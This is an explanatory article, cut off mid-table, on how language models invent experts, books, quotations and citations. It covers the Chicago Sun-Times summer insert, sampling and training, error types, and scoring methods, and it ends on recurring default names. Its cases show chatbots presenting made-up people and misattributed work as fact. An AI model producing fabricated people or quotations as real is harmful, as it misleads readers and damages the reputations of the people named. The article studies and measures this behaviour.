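# Hallucinated experts and false attribution in the answers of large language models

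## How a language model produces a list of experts

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large collections of text and answer questions by writing more text. When asked who the leading experts in a field are, or who wrote a certain paper, a model usually gives an answer that reads like an entry in a reference work, with full names, posts and achievements. Much of it may be right, but some of the people may not exist, and some of the achievements may be someone else's. Such an error is usually called a hallucination, meaning a plausible statement by a language model that is false or has no basis but is presented as fact.

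One of the best-documented cases began with a request for summer reading, and turned out to involve experts as well.

### The Chicago Sun-Times reading list

On May 18, 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times carried "Heat Index", a 64-page summer guide that it had licensed from King Features, a syndicator owned by Hearst. One page recommended 15 books, including ten that did not exist but were attributed to real, well-known novelists. CBS News listed the ten in *"Summer reading list" with AI-generated titles of books that don't exist*: Isabel Allende's *Tidewater Dreams*, Rebecca Makkai's *Boiling Point*, Andy Weir's *The Last Algorithm*, Min Jin Lee's *Nightshade Market*, Percival Everett's *The Rainmakers*, Brit Bennett's *Hurricane Season*, Delia Owens's *Salt and Honey*, Taylor Jenkins Reid's *The Collector's Piece*, Maggie O'Farrell's *Migrations* and Rumaan Alam's *The Longest Day*. Lee said on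 X that she had not written *Nightshade Market* and was not going to.

The first report, 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, described a mixture of books that do not exist and books by other authors, so looking up the titles alone would not have exposed all the false entries. The blurbs were also plausible. Mediaite's *Chicago Sun-Times Apologizes to Readers for AI-Created Summer Reading List* pointed out that most of them named the novelist's actual hit and presented the false book as the follow-up. For example, Makkai's *Boiling Point* was presented as the follow-up to *The Great Believers*, but the book that really came next was *I Have Some Questions for You*. The five genuine entries were at the bottom of the list and were published between 1954 and 2012.

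The writer, a freelancer named Marco Buscaglia, had asked a chatbot for recommendations and not checked them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) reported that he had relied on AI to assemble the whole supplement, which the Inquirer had printed three days before the Sun-Times did. So reporters and readers started checking the people in the supplement's other articles.

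Two of the experts appear not to exist. The insert quoted "Dr. Catherine Furst" as a food anthropologist at Cornell University, but a Cornell spokesperson told Beres and Warzel (2025, *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*) that she did not work there, and they could find no sign that she exists. An article on hammocks quoted a "Dr. Jennifer Campos", professor of leisure studies at the University of Colorado, from a 2023 paper in the *Journal of Contemporary Ethnography*. 404 Media searched the journal and found nothing by her, according to a passage reproduced in Miller (2025, *Sun-Times in AI flap (Updated x2)*). The only Jennifer Campos on the university's website was a former student who works in advertising.

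Other experts were real people, but the insert gave the wrong job or the wrong words for them. It described Mark Ellison as a resource management coordinator for Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Ellison does work in the Smokies, but for Pinnacle Forest Therapy, a company he founded, and he told Beres and Warzel that he had never worked for the park service or spoken to Buscaglia. *The future of newspapers is lies, I guess* (2025), by Kyle Kingsbury, a subscriber writing as aphyr, describes similar checks. Kingsbury wrote to Howard Whiteman, a professor at Murray State University whom the insert quoted on nocturnal animals, and Whiteman could not recall ever saying any of it to anyone. Kingsbury also searched for remarks attributed to the neuroscientist Daniel Levitin and the food writer Padma Lakshmi. He found neither, though both had given interviews to the magazines the insert cited.

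The case is limited as evidence because we don't know which model was used or whether it searched the web. Buscaglia told The Atlantic that he had used ChatGPT, but in *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up by AI*, in the business journal IBJ, he was unsure whether it had been ChatGPT or Claude. He admitted copying the reading list from a chatbot, but we can only infer, though easily, that the chatbot made up any particular quotation. Ellison and Whiteman, the two men who answered, both suspected that a program had found their names near the right subject and put together the rest. Ellison had once written about hammocks for North Carolina's tourism board, and Whiteman writes for regional papers.

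### Next words, training and search

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of one, and an unusual surname may take several. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this many hundreds of times to produce a page-long answer.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each next word in enormous amounts of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the actual next word would have scored a little higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that nothing in this stage marks a sentence as true or false. The model learns to approximate fluent language from examples. This works very well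 for regular patterns, and large models hardly ever misspell a word or leave a parenthesis open. But a person's date of birth or the title of a dissertation follows no pattern, and if the fact was rare in the training text, the model had little to learn from.

Later training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, then reward it for replies that human raters or automatic graders score highly. The model learns to answer a request for ten names with ten numbered lines rather than, for example, more questions of the same kind. These stages could also teach it to leave a gap where it lacks knowledge, but they do so only partly. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to next-word prediction and to tests that count only accuracy,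 both of which reward unwarranted guessing.

The software then picks a token. It could always take the most likely one, but it usually samples, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose three surnames could follow a first name, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. At 0.5, the most likely surname rises to about 66% and the least likely falls to about 11%. At 2, they are at about 42% and 26%, so the three surnames are fairly close to equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely surname approaches 100%.

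Sampling explains why the same question can produce different names on different days. OpenAI gives the example of one of its researchers, Adam Tauman Kalai. When asked, a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation and three different dates for Kalai's birthday, all of them wrong. Such variation would be expected when the probabilities are spread thinly over many candidates. Lowering the temperature would make the answers agree without making them correct, since the most likely title may also be false. A reader who gets the same name three times may then trust it more than they should.

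So far, this section has described closed-book answers, which the model produces from what it learned in training, without search. With retrieval, software fetches documents, usually by a web search, and adds them to the text that the model reads before it answers. The model still produces its answer one word at a time, but a staff page or a list of publications in that text can make the names on it more probable. Chatbots do not search every time, as IBJ notes, and a user may not notice whether an answer used search. Retrieved documents can also be wrong. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recounts how Google's AI Overview, which summarizes search results, repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

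### Ten places to fill

Suppose someone asks a chatbot without search for "the ten leading researchers on X", where X is a small academic specialty. The model begins with something like "Here are ten leading researchers on X", followed by a line break and the number 1.

What comes next is almost certainly a first name. If one person dominates the field, and thousands of pages in the training text mention that person together with X, then nearly all of the probability falls on that name and the first line is likely to be correct. This does happen, and often; closed-book answers about famous people are mostly good. The trouble starts where no name stands out. The model still assigns probabilities, because it does so for any text whatever, and the software still draws a token. Say it draws "Jennifer". The model then computes a surname given "Jennifer", given X and given everything else so far.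 The probability of the full name is the product of the two steps:

P(first name and surname) = P(first name | text so far) × P(surname | text so far and first name)

The probabilities of the first name and the surname can both be reasonably high even if no such person exists. Many academics have one name or the other, but multiplying the probabilities does not establish that anyone has both and works on X.

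Once the model has written a name, everything that follows depends partly on that name. The model next predicts a university that fits the name and specialty, then an achievement that fits all three. If there is an error early in the line, the model makes the later details fit it, and the wording becomes no more tentative. The summer insert similarly gave "Dr. Jennifer Campos" a suitable professorship and a paper in a suitable journal.

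When a language model gives a closed-book answer, it has only its weights to draw on. They encode a great deal of information about people, but the model has no list of people to check a name against before including it. By contrast, a reference database such as OpenAlex, an open catalog of scholarly works and their authors, holds a record for each author, so a search for someone who is not in it returns nothing.

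Each line depends on the lines before it. Lists seldom repeat an entry, so names already written become unlikely, and the model has to produce less obvious ones. The earlier entries also set a pattern, so three professors at large American universities make a fourth more probable. If the request asks for ten experts, a 7 will very probably follow the sixth entry, and a name will follow the 7, whether or not the model has learned of a seventh person who belongs on the list.

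*HALoGEN* (2025), a collection of prompts that tend to provoke hallucinations, tests the pressure to fill a list by including requests for more items than exist. Each request combines a number, a familiar list and a condition about letters. One might ask for four planets that start with the letter M, when only Mercury and Mars do. The right response is to point out the mistake. Planets are easy to count, but nobody knows how many leading researchers a topic has, so neither the model nor the reader has an obvious point at which to stop.

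Newer models are better at reaching the requested number. Many of them can write out working text, commonly called thinking, before they answer, and there they can draft names and drop them again. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, found that switching thinking on almost eliminated lists with too few elements among the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). Factual accuracy improved as well, so the models were not simply padding their lists. But a full-length list is still weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that nearly always gives ten names when asked for ten may have good grounds for only some of them.

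An entry's position in a list is at best a rough guide to whether it is real. Tests of longer answers give some support for trusting earlier entries more. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) had a model write biographies of different lengths, and the share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. That is a small decline for five times the length, and biographies are not lists. On the Sun-Times page, the first ten entries were false and the last five were real. Prevalence, meaning how often a fact appears in the training data, probably explains that page better than position does. Decades of text discuss *Dandelion Wine* and *Atonement*. Buscaglia was writing in February 2025 for the coming summer, and a closed-book model could have seen little or nothing about that season's new novels, though it had seen a lot about Isabel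 Allende.

### Several claims to a line

Each entry in a list of experts makes four claims: that the person exists, holds the stated post, works in the stated field and did the work described. If a model gets each claim right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, a whole entry is correct about 81% of the time. A list of ten entries is then free of error only about 13% of the time, even though 38 of its 40 claims are true on average. Real errors are not independent. If the person does not exist, the other three claims are also false, so a real list would have more fully correct entries than this calculation implies, and more entirely false ones. Still, a model that answers single questions well can easily produce lists that need checking before publication.

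A list of experts also implies that the people left off it do not belong, which is much harder to check. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) studied models that write the answer keys and tests used to grade other systems. The models were good at judging whether a given item belonged to a set, and could state the rule behind the set almost perfectly, but they could not reliably list all its members in one pass, mostly because they left valid ones out. This gap persisted across a 24-fold range of model scale. A reviewer can see and challenge an item that should not be there, but has to redo the list to notice a missing one. The sets in the study had a definite membership, whereas there is no agreed rule for who counts among the "leading researchers on X", so the absence of somebody important can go unnoticed for a long time.

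Every entry in the list has a number, a full name and a short description, whether the probabilities behind the name were overwhelming or close to a coin toss, and the user normally sees none of those probabilities. Shao suggests that the fluent, authoritative tone may itself win people's trust, but concedes that this idea still needs testing. The insert introduced Howard Whiteman of Murray State and Catherine Furst of Cornell in the same way, with a title, a university and a quotation. It took an email to Whiteman and a call to Cornell to learn that only Whiteman was real.

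## The errors a list can contain, and how each is scored

An editor correcting the summer supplement would have had to remove everything about Catherine Furst, but only the quotation from Howard Whiteman. Counting each as one hallucination hides that difference. Asking which claim in an entry is false is more useful, since some claims take a minute to check and others may have no right answer.

### Six errors and the claims they break

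| Error | Definition | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invented person | A named expert for whom nobody can find a real individual in the stated field or post | This person exists |
| Misattribution | A real person credited with a work, finding, post or statement that is not theirs | This person did, holds or said this |
| Misfit | A real expert who does not meet a condition in the request, such as field, decade or career stage | This person answers the question |
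| Unfounded order | A ranking that no stated or agreed measure supports | Number 1 ranks above number 2 |
| Omission | A person who meets the request but is missing from the list | Nobody else belongs here |
| Unsupported source | A reference that does not exist, or does not contain what the entry takes from it | This document backs the entry |

Whether an entry is an invented person or a misattribution depends on what remains once the false details are removed. Mark Ellison's job at the national park is false, but he is a real person who works in the Smokies, so his entry is a misattribution. Jennifer Campos counts as an invented person because, without the false professorship and journal article, all that remains is a name that a former student happens to share. The definition of an invented person includes the words "in the stated field or post" because almost any plausible name belongs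 to somebody.

A misfit is an entry that doesn't fit the request, even if everything in it is true. If someone asks for early-career physicists, for example, a Nobel laureate listed with the right university and prize is a misfit. That entry may well be correct on a list made for a different request, whereas a misattribution, such as a paper credited to the wrong person, would be an error on any list.

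An entry can be correct even when its source doesn't support it. The person exists, fits the request and did the work, but the link doesn't work or the cited article is about something else. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, collected such errors from a system that answered scientists' questions about their own papers. The system used Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from 2023 that is now far behind current models. Although it retrieved passages from the papers before answering, it cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables.

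Some of the mix-ups they found look alike but affect a list of experts differently. In what they call reference confusion, the answer attaches the wrong citation to content, which may leave the claim about the person intact. In source confusion, the answer merges separate papers, so that a technique from one appears in an experiment from another. This usually gives someone credit for a colleague's work, which is a misattribution.

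False citations are also easy to overlook. When ten scientists read the system's answers without guidance, only one noticed false citation details. All ten then used a checklist of error types, and eight noticed them, though a second look may explain part of the gain. The scientists were also checking answers about their own papers, a large advantage that a journalist checking a list of strangers would not have.

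Martin-Boyle and colleagues sorted the errors they found into 20 patterns in seven categories, and they separated incorrect answers from incomplete ones. This distinction corresponds to precision and recall, two standard measures in the study of search engines. Precision is the share of returned items that are right, and recall is the share of right items that the search returned. A list of three genuine experts out of a possible twenty has perfect precision and poor recall. Omission lowers recall, while invented people and misfits lower precision. Asking for more names may fill a gap but will not correct a false entry.

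### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Not everyone accepts the word "hallucination" for these errors, because in medicine it means perceiving something that is not there, and a language model perceives nothing. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for filling a gap in memory with false details, without intending to deceive. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* recounts how researchers at the University of Glasgow argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces bullshit in the sense popularized by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, meaning speech that is indifferent to the truth.

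The Glasgow researchers argue that the same process produces a chatbot's true and false answers, so a false answer is not a malfunction, and a chatbot that gets a name right is still bullshitting. They are confident that chatbots produce "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, and whether a program can intend anything is a much harder question. The researchers also worried that people who think a model misperceives the world will try to fix it by giving it better information, such as a database, and early attempts at this had gone poorly. That was a fair assessment of the chatbots of 2023, but the evidence is now old.

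According to a reply in Times Higher Education, the argument rests on a misunderstanding of both the philosophy and the technology, and Frankfurt's project was a moral one. The moral point has some force, because a student who bluffs through a seminar could have cared about the truth and chose not to, and it is unclear what it would mean to blame a program for the same thing. The claim of indifference to the truth also fits pretraining better than later training, which rewards correct answers, though it rewards lucky guesses too.

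In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao keeps the word "hallucination" and treats hallucinations as a distinct form of misinformation because they have no belief or motive behind them. Much of the research on correcting misinformation assumes a human communicator who has both.

The scoring of a list depends little on who is right. All three words describe how the text came about, and none of them distinguishes a nonexistent professor from a real one in the wrong field. A bigger practical problem is that researchers who agree on the word use it to measure different things. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked models who wrote certain papers. Their main "hallucination rate" rises when a model leaves out a true author, even if every name it gives is correct. Readers therefore need to check the formulas before comparing published rates.

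### Hard cases

Names shared by several people are the hardest to score. Suppose a list includes "Wei Zhang, materials scientist", and a database holds dozens of people called Wei Zhang. If one of them works in materials science, the person is not invented, but the entry may combine one Wei Zhang's university with another's discovery. Under the definitions above, this is a misattribution, because a real person in the field has received someone else's credit. Few audits can detect it. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked 22 models to recommend physicists and checked the names against the publication records of the American Physical Society (APS). They counted a name as real even when several authors matched it, and did not determine which one the model had described.

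The opposite problem arises when the database lacks a real expert. The definition depends on whether the person exists, so this expert is not invented even if the lookup fails. "Not found" would be a better label for the result of a failed lookup. An auditor should use "invented" only after someone has also checked with the employer and the journal and run an ordinary web search, which is roughly what reporters did for Furst and Campos. These checks take perhaps ten minutes a name, so an audit of many thousands of names understandably skips them.

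A model can also be right by luck. Suppose nothing in its training revealed who founded a small laboratory, so it gives equal probability to twenty common surnames and happens to produce the right one. None of the six errors applies, because no claim in the entry is false. The answer is still a hallucination under a definition that covers baseless statements as well as false ones. It would seem not to count under the definition in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, which requires the output to be fabricated or inaccurate. A single answer can't reveal the luck, but repeating the question can, because the right surname would come up only about once in twenty runs. On a multiple-choice test with four options, researchers can subtract the 25% expected from guessing, but an open request for names has no fixed set of options and so no obvious baseline.

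If a novelist asks for five imaginary professors of leisure studies, Jennifer Campos is a good answer. It is not a hallucination, because nobody has presented her as real. If someone later named her as a real professor in a newspaper article, the error would be that person's.

Some requests have no right answer. Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked models for physicists who were "statistical twins" of Kamala Harris or Emmanuel Macron, meaning physicists with similar scholarly metrics and a similar research focus. Neither politician has a record in physics, so no physicist could have met the condition. Some models pointed this out and declined. A model that listed five famous physicists would still have scored perfectly for existence.

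A "top ten" list is a similar but milder case. The ten most cited authors in a given database have a correct order, which a list can get wrong. But there is no agreed measure for ranking the ten leading researchers, so any order is unfounded, even if no one disputes it. In the physics audit, models were prompted to order their lists by the scientists' relevance. None of the audit's nine measures scores that order. This was probably the right choice, because nothing in the publication records defines relevance.

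### Scoring a list of ten names

In an invented example, a graduate student asks a chatbot for ten early-career researchers on coral disease, with one paper by each, and gets ten names. The student finds eight of the people in a reference database or on a university's website. Of those eight, two have been professors for decades and one studies fish, which leaves five who fit the request. One of the five did not write the paper listed beside her name, so four entries are fully correct. The student also has a reference set of 20 people who meet the request, compiled from recent conference programs, and it includes all five who fit.

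Share that exist = names that exist / names listed = 8/10 = 0.8

Share that fit = names that exist and meet the request / names listed = 5/10 = 0.5

Share that fit and have the right credit = 4/10 = 0.4

Recall = names from the reference set that the list includes / size of the reference set = 5/20 = 0.25

All four numbers describe the same list, so a developer could truthfully report that 80% of the experts were real even though the student could use only four of the ten entries without correcting them. Recall looks worst, but it could not have exceeded 0.5, because a list of ten can include at most half of a set of 20.

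Each share above is a fraction of all the names listed. Dividing by only the names that exist would raise the score for fit to 5/8, or about 0.63, but that score would measure how many of the real people fit the request. Published scores for fit can be higher than those for existence when the two cover different requests. In the physics audit, Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, scored 0.68 for existence across all requests and 0.74 for the right decade across only the requests that specified a decade.

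This way of counting also stops at the first claim that fails. Once the fish researcher is counted as a misfit, nobody needs to check the paper beside that name. Martin-Boyle and colleagues instead recorded every error that applied to an answer. This shows more fully what went wrong, but the errors total more than the number of faulty answers.

A scoring program needs a mechanical rule for "fit", and the rule is always cruder than the request. Espín-Noboa and Méndez accept a physicist for a field if the person has published in the matching category of APS journals, and for a decade if any of the person's publications fall within it. They count a publishing career of ten years or less as early-career, and one of 20 years or more as senior. Because they infer career length from the span between publications, someone who published from 1950 to 1958 and then left physics would apparently pass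 as early-career, though few people asking for young researchers would mean someone like that.

Recall is missing from the physics audit, as it is from many others, because it requires a complete set of right answers. The audit does have an indirect check, which it calls parity. It compares the make-up of a list with that of the whole database:

Parity = 1 − ½ × (sum over all groups of |group's share of the list − group's share of the database|)

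If women make up 10% of a list and 25% of the database, and men the rest, parity is 1 − ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.85. A low value suggests that the list leaves out many people from some group, but it does not identify any of them. Parity is also measured against the database, although the group of leading researchers may differ from the field as a whole for reasons unrelated to the model.

The scores cover only the lists that the auditors could use. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, returned a usable list in 43% of its runs in the physics audit, so its existence score of 0.90 covers only those runs. Whether a model deserves credit for declining to produce a list is a separate question about how to score abstention.

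### Scoring order and repetition

If the request defines an order, a rank correlation measures how closely the list follows it. Kendall's tau is the easiest to interpret. It takes every possible pair of names and checks whether the list puts them in the same order as the reference ranking does:

Tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, runs from 1 for an identical order to −1 for a complete reversal. The five researchers who fitted the coral request make ten pairs. If the list reverses two of those pairs compared with a ranking by total citations, tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A random shuffle of five names would score at least that high about 12% of the time. If the student instead ranks the researchers by citations in the past three years, the same list might reverse six pairs, and tau would be −0.2. Tau can show that an order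 agrees with a particular measure, but not that the measure was the right one.

Repetition raises a different question, which is whether the model gives the same names when someone asks again. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of names that two lists share divided by the number of distinct names on either:

Jaccard overlap = names on both lists / distinct names on either list

The overlap between two lists is the number of names they share divided by the number of distinct names across both, regardless of order. This score falls faster than people tend to expect as the lists share fewer names. Two lists of ten that share eight names contain 12 distinct names, so their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. If they share five, it is 5/15, or 0.33. The score for repeated names within one list is 1 minus the ratio of distinct names to lines.

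Espín-Noboa and Méndez sent most of their models each prompt twice a day for 31 days and averaged the overlap between each list and the one before it. This average detects large changes from one list to the next but would miss a slow drift. If a model replaced one name in a list of ten each time, the overlap would be 9/11, or 0.82, at every step, but after ten steps the list might contain none of the original names.

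A high overlap makes a result easier to reproduce, but a model that always returns the same invented professor also has an overlap of 1. A low overlap suggests a problem when the request is narrow and has few right answers. For a broad request such as "physicists", two very different lists could both be excellent.

### Scoring the authors of a paper

A paper has a definite set of authors, so both wrong names and missing names are easy to count. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, models from 2024 and 2025, the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked for the authors. For each answer they counted M, the names that matched, H, the names that the model gave wrongly, and U, the true authors that it missed. Their main measure is:

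Author-list error = (H + U) / (M + H + U)

This is 1 minus the Jaccard overlap between the model's list and the true one. In another invented example, Adams, Baker and Chen wrote a paper, and a model answers with Adams, Baker, Davis and Evans. Then M = 2, H = 2 and U = 1, so the error is 3/5, or 0.6. Zhong and colleagues also define four other measures, and the same answer gets a different score on most of them.

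| Measure | Formula | Score for M = 2, H = 2, U = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Author-list error | (H + U) / (M + H + U) | 0.60 |
| Error relative to the longer list | 1 − M / max(M + H, M + U) | 0.50 |
| Harmonic error | 2HU / ((M + H)U + (M + U)H) | 0.40 |
| Wrong names only | H / (M + H) | 0.50 |
| Missed authors only | U / (M + U) | 0.33 |

The harmonic version is zero whenever the errors are all false additions or all omissions, so a model that names all three true authors and adds five false ones gets a perfect score. The main measure doesn't have this problem, but it counts every substitution twice, once for the wrong name and once for the missing author. If a model gets three of five authors right and replaces the other two, 40% of its names are wrong but its error is 0.57.

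The choice of measure made little difference to their conclusions. For GPT-4o, the correlations across papers among the main measure, the harmonic measure and the measure relative to the longer list were all above 0.98. These correlations are less reassuring than they look, because all five measures equal 1 when an answer contains no true author, which was the normal result for obscure papers. The measures differ mostly on partly correct answers, which were the minority.

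These formulas do not distinguish invented people from real people wrongly named as authors, so an authorship error rate cannot measure how often models make people up. Davis may not exist, or may be a real colleague of Adams who had nothing to do with the paper, and H goes up by one either way. Zhong and colleagues describe such names as fabricated, but their data show only that the names are not on the paper. The prompt also offered no way to decline, so a model without the relevant knowledge could only produce names.

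### When a name counts as a match

All these scores depend on a program that checks whether two names refer to the same person. If the program requires identical spelling, it will not match "Bill" with "William", a married name with a birth name, or one transliteration of a Russian or Chinese name with another, and so it will count real people as invented. If it matches names too loosely, it will count invented people as real.

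Zhong and colleagues require the last name and first initial to match. This rule suits their test, because the prompt asks models to abbreviate first names and the program compares the answer with only a few true authors. It would be a poor rule for checking whether somebody exists, because Wei Zhang and Wen Zhang would count as one person, and for a common surname nearly every initial would match somebody in a large database.

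Espín-Noboa and Méndez use a more elaborate procedure. Their program removes titles and accents, ignores capitalization, then compares full names and their parts using Jaro–Winkler similarity, which scores two strings from 0 to 1 by how many characters they share in roughly the same places, with a bonus for the same beginning. Full names must score at least 0.85 and parts of names at least 0.7, and at least five of nine comparisons must succeed. The procedure tolerates typing errors well, but it cannot distinguish them from different names. For example, Chen and Cheng score 0.96. The program also compares names with alternative forms from OpenAlex, which allows it to match some people who have published under more than one name.

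A language model can do the matching instead. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4o grade its own answers against the true author lists, and for 96.9% of papers its error score was within 0.1 of the fixed rule's. They kept the fixed rule because it is free and always gives the same result. The agreement is good evidence that the matching works on this task, though agreement was easy when an answer contained no correct names. Both methods relied on the same author lists, so neither could reveal a mistake in the lists.

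### Gaps in the database

A reference database that covers 90% of the real experts in a field will mark about one real name in ten as invented. A model that made no errors at all would then appear to invent 10% of its experts. At the same time, some invented names will match a real person by chance. Let p be the true share of listed names that exist, c the share of real experts whom the database covers, and f the chance that an invented name matches somebody in it. The score that an auditor observes is:

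Observed share = p × c + (1 − p) × f

If 95% of a model's names are real, the database covers 90% of real experts, and no invented name matches an entry, the observed share of real names is 0.855. The model then seems to invent 14.5% of its names, almost three times the true 5%. If only 80% of the names are real and half of the invented ones match an entry, the same coverage gives an observed share of 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82. This is close to the true 0.80 only because two large errors nearly cancel out. In every hundred names, the check rejects eight real people and accepts ten invented ones.

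An auditor can correct for this by estimating c and f. They can estimate c by looking up a sample of people who certainly work in the field, and get a rough value for f by looking up names made by pairing first names and surnames at random. The corrected share is then (observed share − f) / (c − f). With the numbers above, that is (0.82 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8, the true value.

The correction assumes that coverage is the same for everyone, which it rarely is. Publication databases cover famous academics almost completely, and models name famous academics most often, so the real gap in coverage may be much smaller than 10% for a broad request and larger for an obscure specialty. Databases can also miss practitioners. A forest-therapy guide such as Mark Ellison may be the right person to ask about forest therapy and have no author record anywhere. Since models are also weakest on obscure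 people, some of the apparent rise in invented names from famous fields to obscure ones may come from missing database records.

The physics audit reduces the gap by asking only for physicists who have published in APS journals, so anyone outside its APS records has failed to meet the request. But the existence score counts a distinguished physicist who never published in an APS journal the same as someone who does not exist. The records end in 2020, and the models answered in late 2025 and early 2026, so a physicist whose first APS paper came out in 2021 would also look invented. Requests for early-career researchers are the most likely to turn up such people.

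Even a person or paper that a database covers can be hard to find in it. Zhong and colleagues took their sample of papers from one database and looked up each title in another, Semantic Scholar. At the last step of their filtering, they dropped 13.5% of the remaining records because the title or the first author's surname did not match. In some of these cases, the search had returned a different paper. A checker who counted every failed lookup as a hallucination would have mislabeled many genuine papers.

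### How many names are enough

If eight of ten names exist, the natural estimate is 80%, but ten names say little about how a model usually performs. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true share. For an observed share s, a sample of n names and 95% confidence, with z = 1.96, it is:

(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For eight real names out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.94, so the model might invent half its experts or hardly any. The simpler formula in many introductory textbooks, s ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n), would put the upper limit at 1.05, although a share cannot exceed 1. With 80 real names out of 100, the Wilson interval narrows to between 0.71 and 0.87. Even ten out of ten is compatible with a true share as low as 0.72. Someone who asks two chatbots one question each and gets eight real names from one and six from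 the other has therefore learned almost nothing about which is better.

The formula also assumes that the names on a list are independent. They are not, because a model that knows a field well tends to get most of the list right. Repeating the question adds less information than the total number of names would imply. If 62 runs return the same ten physicists, they produce 620 names but only ten different people to check. Those runs show very precisely how the model answers that one prompt. To learn how often it invents experts in general, an auditor needs to ask about many fields, including some in which hardly anyone is famous.

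## Experts who do not exist

A language model can assemble the name of a nonexistent professor, such as Catherine Furst, one likely word at a time, and it often repeats names across requests. For some requests, a few names take up much of the probability, and a model gives the same name to a volcano expert, a therapist and an astronaut. This built-in tendency toward certain names is called a name prior.

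### Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen

In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tested nine versions of Claude, at least ten of GPT and one of Gemini between March and May 2026. They wrote three sets of 30 prompts. The first set asked for one fictional expert, such as a marine biologist, the second for two who work together, and the third for three. Not every GPT version received every set. They ran the prompts at a temperature of 1 and counted the names in the answers.

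Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers to the single-expert prompts. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, produced Elena Vasquez in about two thirds. GPT models most often produced Elara Voss, but in no more than 23% of answers. When the prompts asked for two experts, Aris Thorne often appeared with Lena Petrova (37% of answers) and Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen, while no other name regularly appeared with Elara Voss. In 20% of Claude Opus 4's answers to the three-person prompts, an Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo joined Vasquez and Chen.

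The table gives the Claude results as the number of answers, out of 30, that contained each name.

| Claude version | Vasquez, one expert requested | Vasquez, two requested | Chen, two requested | Both, two requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 7 |
| Opus 4 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
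| Opus 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Brzozowski and Chung conclude that the two names occur together far more often than chance would allow. Their main example, Sonnet 4, supports this only weakly. The names occurred together in seven of its answers, compared with an expected 18 × 9 / 30 = 5.4 if they were independent, and chance alone would produce seven or more almost one time in five. Across all nine versions, though, the names occurred together 26 times against about 13 expected, so the link is probably real. Part of it may come from the prompts, since a request for a thriller could favor both names and a request for a grant proposal neither.

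The paper also concludes that Anthropic actively suppressed the names from one release to the next. The fall from 20 answers in Sonnet 4 to two in Sonnet 4.5 is too large to be chance. But the five Opus versions gave 9, 5, 9, 7 and 3, which is about as much variation as a constant rate would produce with so few prompts. The paper also gives Sonnet 4's rate as 66% in one place and 73% in another. Even a real decline doesn't show that anyone intended it, because new training data can change a model's habits as a side effect. Elena Vasquez had already replaced an earlier default name, Elena Rodriguez, and nobody suggests that Anthropic planned that change.

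A name can also become rare on one set of prompts and remain dominant on another. Voss, whose own surname kept turning up in Claude's suggestions, describes a test of this kind in the blog post *AI Names*. Voss asked Sonnet 4.5 to name characters for a novel, 100 times for each role. The software developer was Marcus Chen all 100 times. A woman living in York was always called Eleanor, with the surname Hartley in half the answers. The plumbers' names varied much more, and the most common, Mario Castellano, came up 17 times. How often a model produces Marcus Chen therefore depends heavily on the character's job.

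### Where the names come from

Models may invent experts called Elena Vasquez because the name is common in their training data. One of the few direct tests of this idea concerns fiction. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI write 20,000 stories from plain prompts such as "Write a story." Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Hamilton and Mimno then looked for these names in published novels and in the publicly available training data of the Allen Institute's OLMo 3.

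| Text | "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 |
| Contemporary English novels | 2.7 |
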